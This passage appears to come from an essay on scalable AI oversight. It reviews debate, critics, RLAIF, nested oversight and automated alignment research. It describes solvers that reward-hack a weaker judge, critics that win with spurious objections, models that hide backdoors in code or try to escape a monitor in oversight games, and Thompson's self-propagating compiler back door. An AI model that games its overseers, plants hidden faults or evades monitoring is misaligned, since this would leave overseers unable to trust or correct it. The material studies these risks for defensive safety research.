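A *critic* is a model that points out flaws in an answer for a judge to consider. Suppose N+1 has changed ten thousand lines of code, and a critic claims that line 4,212 sends a payment before checking the cap. The judge can check this claim by reading a few lines instead of ten thousand. As with a proof, the judge doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the claim, so the critic can be a second copy of N+1. But this works only for objections, because the judge has no way to check a critic's claim that nothing is wrong.

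In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. To see why the judge could be much weaker, suppose one debater claims that 1,024 invoices add up to 50,000 pounds and the other denies it. The judge can't add up 1,024 numbers, so it asks the first debater for the subtotals of the two halves and checks that they add up to 50,000. If the claimed total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the second debater says which. The judge then repeats the process on that half, and after ten rounds it has only one invoice to read.

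Real arguments rarely divide so neatly. A debater can also make an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a mistake but is so tangled that the opponent can't find it. Theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce this problem, but the experiments below mostly use simpler ones.

A judge's verdicts can also become training data. A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict which answers a judge would prefer and scores the attempts in RL. People can train one with AI help, for instance by having N criticise each answer before a person rates it. A laboratory can also drop the human ratings and use N's verdicts directly as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

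The judge's mistakes might do limited harm here because of *weak-to-strong generalisation*. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels is sometimes more accurate than those labels. One explanation is that the strong model already understands the task, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. As with Wong and colleagues' monitors, scattered errors should do less harm than systematic ones, which N+1 could learn to copy.

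### Early experiments with debate

The 2018 proposal included small experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images. Later researchers mostly tested debate on reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard questions about a text. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help when the debaters could see the text and the judge couldn't, but this worked with skilled human debaters and not with GPT-4. By 2024, Khan and colleagues had made the same kind of debate work with language models.

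Some of this success seems to have come from the debaters quoting passages that the judge could not see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave weak judges the same information as the debaters, and the results were mixed. Their design is closer to the laboratory's problem, because N can read every line N+1 writes but may not be able to tell what is wrong with it.

Research on critics was more encouraging. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code, although critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. Critics will therefore keep up only if their ability to find flaws improves at least as fast as the flaws become harder to find.

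### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answers. Acting as the critic, the same model then agreed or disagreed with each answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only the argument for the answer.

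The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score. The score averages how well the judge handles correct answers and incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Change in score | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
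|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | No clear change | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | No clear change | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly summarised the critique instead of checking it.

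Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. But a laboratory can easily test the two conditions on its own tasks before relying on a critic. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the laboratory can probably skip them.

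### What happens when N+1 trains against the judge

These results are for models that weren't being trained on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic still helps when models are trained on those verdicts. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and received a reward of $1 - r$. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

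Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned persuasive habits unrelated to mathematics. The judge's verdicts also grew shorter and more superficial. With the critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver kept most of what it had learned.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded for the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

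$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues rightly put more weight on how long the accuracy lasted. A laboratory without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it can't stop the run at the right moment.

In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restricts it. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The word limit has a drawback, because some real errors take longer to explain.

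The instructions in the prompt mattered much less than the reward. The researchers told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them. They also told a version of the solver to give wrong answers, but after training it was about as accurate as the others. They call this a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a goal a model has learned.

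The researchers also found that critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit, which suggests that a laboratory could use N+1 as its own critic and N only as the judge. When they weakened the judge, adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made the verdicts more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such a round, but they measured single verdicts, whereas a training run gives the solver many chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

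Mathematics is a favourable case because a judge can check individual steps. Nobody has shown that the same training works for questions such as whether an explanation is misleading.

### Human judges and their prior beliefs

The final judge may also be a person assisted by models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three short turns each.

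Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one side. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% is still a poor basis for approving anything important. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

Language models benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges already answered most questions correctly, which left fewer errors for a debate to correct. Even so, a laboratory can't assume that a method that helps people will also help N.

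An older and more troubling result comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5 answered three of each person's four correctly. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting GPT-3.5's answer every time.

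Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. They did better than the other participants on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, though not significantly better overall. Some of the other participants who overruled GPT-3.5 had noticed that it contradicted itself, which a model that deceives competently would avoid doing.

In a second study, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to check each of GPT-4's answers through online research. The group that also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, and the other group scored 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

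Engineers who work with N every day will also know that it is usually right, so they may well approve its verdicts without checking them. The combined accuracy of the engineers and N can hide this. If N is right 95% of the time, engineers who approve every verdict will also be right 95% of the time, but they will catch none of its mistakes. The laboratory should therefore measure separately how many of N's wrong verdicts the engineers overturn.

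### Rating overseers like chess players

N will eventually have to judge models much more capable than itself. To estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated it as a contest and borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the overseen model has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

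$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as the model it oversees wins 50% of games. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9%, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91%.

Each model in the study has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as the overseen model, because the roles need different skills. The researchers worked these out from the results of games between all pairs of models. They then compared them with each model's general ability $g$, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a curve with three parts:

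$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model whose general ability is below $g_1$ is too weak to play the game at all, so small improvements don't change its skill at the game. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $m$ points of skill. Above $g_2$, the model already plays perfectly, so its skill stays flat. This pattern appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers left out a flat part if the data didn't justify including it.

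### The four games

In *Mafia*, five villagers act as the overseers and try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes. In *Debate*, the overseer reads an argument between two models and decides which is right. In *Backdoor Code*, the overseen model must hide a fault in a program that still passes its ordinary tests, and the overseer must notice the fault. In *Wargames*, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates events and decides at the end whether the AI escaped.

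The table shows how the two ratings changed as models became more capable. The last column gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model's general rating is 400 points higher, assuming the laboratory uses the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | Overseer's rating | Overseen model's rating | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
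| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, an overseer acting at random almost never wins. The more promising result for debate is that more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

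In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. Among the faults that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to detect. The steep rise in wins is therefore less alarming than it looks, because it reflects programming skill more than skill at deception. It may level off once most models can write a working fault.

All the figures in the last column are extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, less than the 400 in question. The researchers extended their fitted lines and assumed that neither side's skill levels off.

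Games like these help compare designs because they can show whether added capability helps the overseer more than the overseen model. A laboratory can then choose arrangements where it does. The games are much less useful for estimating the chance that real oversight will succeed. Their models deceived because they were prompted to, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. In Wargames, the outcome depended on how one language model tends to tell stories. A real N+1 could spread a fault over many files or wait until nobody was looking closely, and two debaters could cooperate to mislead the judge. The real case could also be easier, because N+1 may not try to deceive anyone.

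### A chain of overseers

In *nested oversight*, each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The gap at each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed. If step $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$, the whole chain succeeds with probability $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$.

Suppose the laboratory wants to oversee a model 400 points above N. In this simplified, invented case, being the overseer is worth 400 points, perhaps because the overseer can see all the records and the other model can't. Each point of general ability also adds one point of skill in either role. If the chain has $n$ equal steps, each overseer faces a model $400/n$ points above it, which leaves it with a net advantage of $400 - 400/n$. The chain then succeeds with probability

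$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1 - 1/n)}}\right)^{n}$$

| Steps | Net advantage at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Going from one step to two helps because each step becomes much easier. To match the single step, each of the two would have to succeed 70.7% of the time, and each succeeds 76.0% of the time. Adding a third step makes each one only slightly easier. To match the two-step chain, each of the three would have to succeed 83.3% of the time, but each succeeds only 82.3% of the time. Further steps add more chances to fail, while making each step easier by less and less. An overseer with a 400-point advantage fails about one time in eleven even against a model of its own ability, so in a long enough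 chain at least one step will almost certainly fail.

If the role gave no advantage, a single step would succeed 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%. Nested oversight therefore needs a game that already favours the overseer.

Engels and colleagues found the same patterns with their fitted curves. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the overseer gains more from added capability, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for larger gaps. In every game, the chance of success generally falls as the gap widens.

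The calculation assumes that a model is trustworthy once its overseer has won the game. In practice, model N approves model N+1 on the evidence available at the time, and a fault it misses could affect every later judgement. The researchers studied each step separately, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

### Letting results decide how cautious to be

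An overseer that isn't sure about an action can still express concern, and the laboratory has to decide how much concern is enough to block it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust this automatically. At each step the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score each action. With $q_i(a)$ for the score from overseer $i$, the total concern about an action is how far its scores differ from those of the default:

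$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i \lvert q_i(a) - q_i(a_0) \rvert$$

If $U(a)$ is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, the system picks the action with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a)$. A large $\lambda$ makes the system cautious. After each action, the system learns whether the result was bad ($\ell = 1$) or acceptable ($\ell = 0$) and updates

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha)$$

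where $\alpha$ is the share of bad results the laboratory will accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a bad result raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and an acceptable one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 acceptable results to cancel one bad one, so $\lambda$ holds steady when one result in twenty is bad, which is the 5% target. If bad results are more frequent, caution keeps growing until the system always chooses the safe default. The long-run share of bad results therefore can't stay above the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

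The researchers tested this on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, they told it to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then reviewed each patch in ten separate calls. Using the most thorough patch every time solved 29.0% of the issues, but 55.0% of the patches were vulnerable. The minimal patch was always safe and solved 12.0%. When the target rate for vulnerable patches was 5%, the system deployed them for 5.0% of the issues and solved 14.3%.

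The method met its target, but the overseers seem to have contributed little to that. Without them, the laboratory could use the thorough patch on a random 9% of issues and the minimal patch on the rest. About 5% of its patches would then be vulnerable, and it would solve about 13.5% of the issues, only two or three fewer out of 300 than with the overseers. The guarantee comes from learning the true result after each action. The researchers knew these results because they had planted the vulnerabilities, but a laboratory usually doesn't know them. If N supplies the results instead, the guarantee covers only the faults N can detect.

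The automatic adjustment has some value of its own. When the researchers suddenly made planted vulnerabilities much more common, it kept the rate within about two percentage points of the target, which a fixed random share could not do. In text-based adventure games, the method also cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. But the researchers acknowledge that limiting the average rate is the wrong way to prevent a rare disaster. A 5% target over 300 issues allows 15 vulnerable patches, and a single one may be enough to cause a disaster.

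Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a person should step in. An agent chooses whether to act or ask, a person chooses whether to trust or oversee, and the two learn to save their attention for risky moments. The person can't overrule an agent that acts without asking, so this approach suits a careless agent better than one trying to get past oversight.

### When the overseer has the same fault

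The central objection to all these methods is that N may share the fault it is looking for. N and N+1 probably come from the same laboratory and learned from much of the same text, with similar rewards. If that process trained both models to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, N will approve a transcript full of it. Kenton and colleagues used a judge and a solver with similar architectures and training data, and they warn that a wider gap between the two could bring different kinds of failure.

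N may be too lenient for another reason. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate the same output as more correct and less harmful when it appears to be their own. The bias seems stronger for poor outputs, where a reviewer most needs to be strict, and letting models reason more did not consistently reduce it. In computer-use tasks, the bias was sometimes large enough for a model to accept unsafe actions.

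This bias matters most if N reviews its own work, such as the repairs it wrote for flawed tasks. The laboratory can reduce it by starting a fresh conversation and not saying who wrote the work. The finding concerns outputs that a model takes to be its own, so it doesn't establish that N would be equally lenient towards N+1. However, two closely related models might write so similarly that hiding the author's name isn't enough to prevent the bias.

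One reply to the objection is to test N with planted faults, as Overman and Bayati did with vulnerabilities. A high score is evidence only about the kinds of fault planted, so N shouldn't choose them. Better sources of faults are past incidents, people and another company's model. The engineers should also include plenty of sound work in the test, because an overseer that flags everything would catch every planted fault.

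Another reply is to use an overseer with different training, perhaps from another developer. Carro and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this from panels of language models that discussed a debate before deciding. In panels of identical models, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer was corrected, while in panels of different models the pattern reversed. But no panel design significantly improved the models' accuracy, even with more judges, so using different models is weak protection on its own.

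Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, and a laboratory may not want to show its unreleased model's work to a competitor's system. If it has a second overseer, it can give both overseers the same planted faults and count how many of N's misses the second one catches.

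## Having AI systems design and test the safeguards

Comparing two overseers on planted faults is a small research project. Somebody has to design the faults, run the test and interpret the result. The laboratory could give N the whole job of proposing a safeguard, building it, testing it and reporting how well it works.

Suppose N+1 tends to agree with users who are wrong. In each round, N would read earlier research, propose a way to train the habit out, write the code, retrain a copy of N+1 and measure the change. People would have to choose the measurement before the first round, because N would make whatever changes improve the score. After the last round, they would have to decide whether the better score means the model is safer.

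### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this loop on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each behaviour, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. A further benchmark, hidden from the agents, measured whether the improvement carried over to something new.

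| Failure | What the model does wrong | What was new in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Users who push back repeatedly |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Unfamiliar games |
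| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | A different privacy regulation |
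| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent described its method in a short paper before it had any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could read one another's results and reuse their code.

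For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score for $k$ benchmarks is the geometric mean, $(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_k)^{1/k}$, where $c_i$ is the fraction of the gap closed on benchmark $i$. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't ignore the hard ones.

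According to Anthropic, which supported the work, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in Petri, an auditing tool in which another model invents new scenarios and talks to the model under test. The gains did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, so a laboratory should use several benchmarks.

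The methods probably made the model worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but the tests had so few questions that only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

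The blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, argues that fixes are judged by an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible human. The paper claims only that they are judged by evaluations chosen in advance. This weaker claim is right, because fallible people chose the evaluations. Before accepting a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses to check that the labels were correct and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to measure.

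A later scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these became a reported method. However, Opus 4.8 also did the scanning, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that it doesn't recognise.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, which the team then implemented and scored. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

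Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

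A second attempt might have helped the human researchers a lot. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and an idea scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark.

The agents' lead on deception also depends on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's methods. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Those two methods also shared a central idea: training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

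Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas, which did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. They suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But both groups of agents had read a survey of published research, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. In a single trial, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%. So the agents still seem to depend on people's ideas, at least the published ones.

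The agents cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid 150. Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine the best ones, which makes sense at those prices.

### A weaker model working on a stronger one

In these experiments a strong model fixed much weaker ones, whereas the laboratory needs each model to fix its successor. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

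Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it covers only ten failures and the production procedure has to deal with many more. Petri was also an independent test in the main experiments, but here it supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was optimizing. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general capability, so the result is promising for small steps between generations but gives little evidence about large ones.

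A high score in a small experiment may also fail to carry over to a real product. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on the correct labels was closed. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers adapted one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production system, the improvement was half a point, which could be noise.

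### Research without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions with no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on this model on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that has shifted from what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and web access. The two papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

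The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' first ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking their approaches. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

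Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, and the main agent caught the errors when subagents misreported results. The agents' conclusions were still poor, so a laboratory can't rely on a research report just because an honest agent wrote it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that the submissions were written by an AI. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but the researchers have not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

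Since the two studies used the same model, the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. An agent that receives a score can submit a bad method, see that it failed and try another, and only one of its 150 attempts has to be good. The agents in the second study had to judge for themselves whether an idea deserved a better experiment, and they judged badly. A reliable AI reviewer could in principle provide the missing score. The AI reviewers were right to reject both papers, but that doesn't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

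The laboratory can score attempts to make N+1 flatter users less often, but not attempts to find out why it flatters them or whether the flattery will lead to something worse.

### The case for AI-assisted safety work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the phrase "AI for AI safety" for the strategy of using AI labour to make more capable AI safe. He describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and the more capable systems speed it up further. In the second, AI systems improve safeguards, so people can safely use more capable systems, which can improve the safeguards again. He argues that if only the first loop benefits from AI labour, people will probably soon have systems they can't control, unless they hold back development for a long time.

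Carlsmith thinks the best time to do this work is a "sweet spot" when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but, given people's precautions, not capable enough to disempower humanity. If developers are willing to pause only once, pausing then would improve safety more than pausing earlier. He acknowledges that this period may be very short, or may never occur because AI systems gain both abilities at the same time.

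Carlsmith takes three objections most seriously. People may be unable to evaluate the AI's work or get its full effort, the AI may sabotage safety work in particular, and the work may give it dangerous opportunities to act on its own. Some critics reject the strategy altogether. Leahy and colleagues, whom he quotes, think people have to align AI systems before they can safely use them for such work.

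That criticism seems too strong for tasks like the ten failures, where unproven agents produced fixes that other people could test. But Carlsmith's two loops make a related problem easy to see. AI labour helps most where results are easy to measure, and capability is usually easier to measure than safety. Chen and colleagues share this worry. Their agents could test a method in about half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so research on those failures could fall behind even with plenty of AI labour.

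### Whether the builder must be trusted

Whether an untrustworthy builder produces an untrustworthy safeguard depends on how people can check the work.

If AI system N writes the gatekeeper along with a proof that it meets its specification, N's honesty hardly matters, and people can concentrate on checking the specification and the rest of the trusted base.

A monitor is harder to check. The engineers can test N's probe on planted cases that N has never seen. This will reveal a probe that is bad overall, but it is less likely to reveal one that fails only in rare cases. If N had arranged for the probe to fail on one cheating attempt in 10,000, a test with 3,000 planted cases would have only a 26% chance of including such an attempt. The engineers can reduce this risk by training the probe themselves, which takes little compute. They then have to trust N only for the labels, and they can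 check a sample of those.

A fix for N+1 is similar. It is a retrained model, which people can test for the failures they know about. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. An agent working from the earlier tests would not have learned from its scores that these behaviours needed fixing.

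Some research conclusions allow neither kind of check. Suppose N reports that N+1's flattery will not develop into deliberate deception. A proof checker can't verify that claim, and the engineers can't plant cases from N+1's future, so they have to judge N's argument themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that they could accept a wrong conclusion even if N is not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people overlook. An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

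Combining many findings creates another problem. Suppose five studies suggest that N+1 is safe, and each would have a 20% chance of looking reassuring if it were not. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five would mislead is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw, such as a wrong assumption by N, that would make all of them look reassuring. The chance of being misled rises to

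$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^5 \approx 5\%$$

Even if every study is correct within its scope, the overall assessment could still be far too confident. The laboratory could have people design some of the studies, or use another company's model, but it can only estimate how much that reduces the shared risk.

### A fault that leaves no trace in the source

In the research plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, AI systems form a chain, as in nested oversight. System N helps to assess system N+1, which then helps to assess system N+2. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, the programmer Ken Thompson described one way a fault can persist from one generation of a program to the next.

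His example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into the executable code that a machine runs. Programmers often use a compiler to build its own next version. Thompson imagined someone changing a compiler's source code in two ways. The first change makes the compiler recognise a login program and add a back door, a hidden way in. The second makes it recognise its own source code and add both changes again. The attacker builds this compiler, installs it and then restores the original source.

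Let $c$ be the clean source code of the compiler, and let $h$ and $t$ be the honest and tainted executables. Writing $k(p)$ for the result of using compiler $k$ on source code $p$, we have

$$h(c) = h \qquad\qquad t(c) = t$$

Someone who reads $c$ will find nothing wrong with it. Rebuilding the compiler from $c$ reproduces whichever version they started with, so the back door survives every rebuild. Only examining the executable code would reveal it.

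Something similar could happen when N helps to train N+1. Engineers could read the training code and find nothing wrong with it, but N may have graded the attempts or selected the data. If N accepts a certain shortcut when grading, N+1 could learn to accept it too, and N+1 would then grade N+2. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. The comparison is loose, because the tainted compiler copies itself exactly, while a habit passed on through training could fade or grow stronger. The AI case is worse in one respect, because an expert can find a back door in executable code, but nobody can yet read a network's weights that way.

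### A compiler that cannot pass the fault on

The computer scientist Adam Chlipala has proposed a challenge that would block Thompson's attack. Researchers would build a compiler that repeatedly compiles itself and gets better each time, with a proof that it stays correct. A compiler $k$ is correct if every program it produces behaves as its source code specifies:

$$\forall p:\ \text{behaviour}(k(p)) = \text{behaviour}(p)$$

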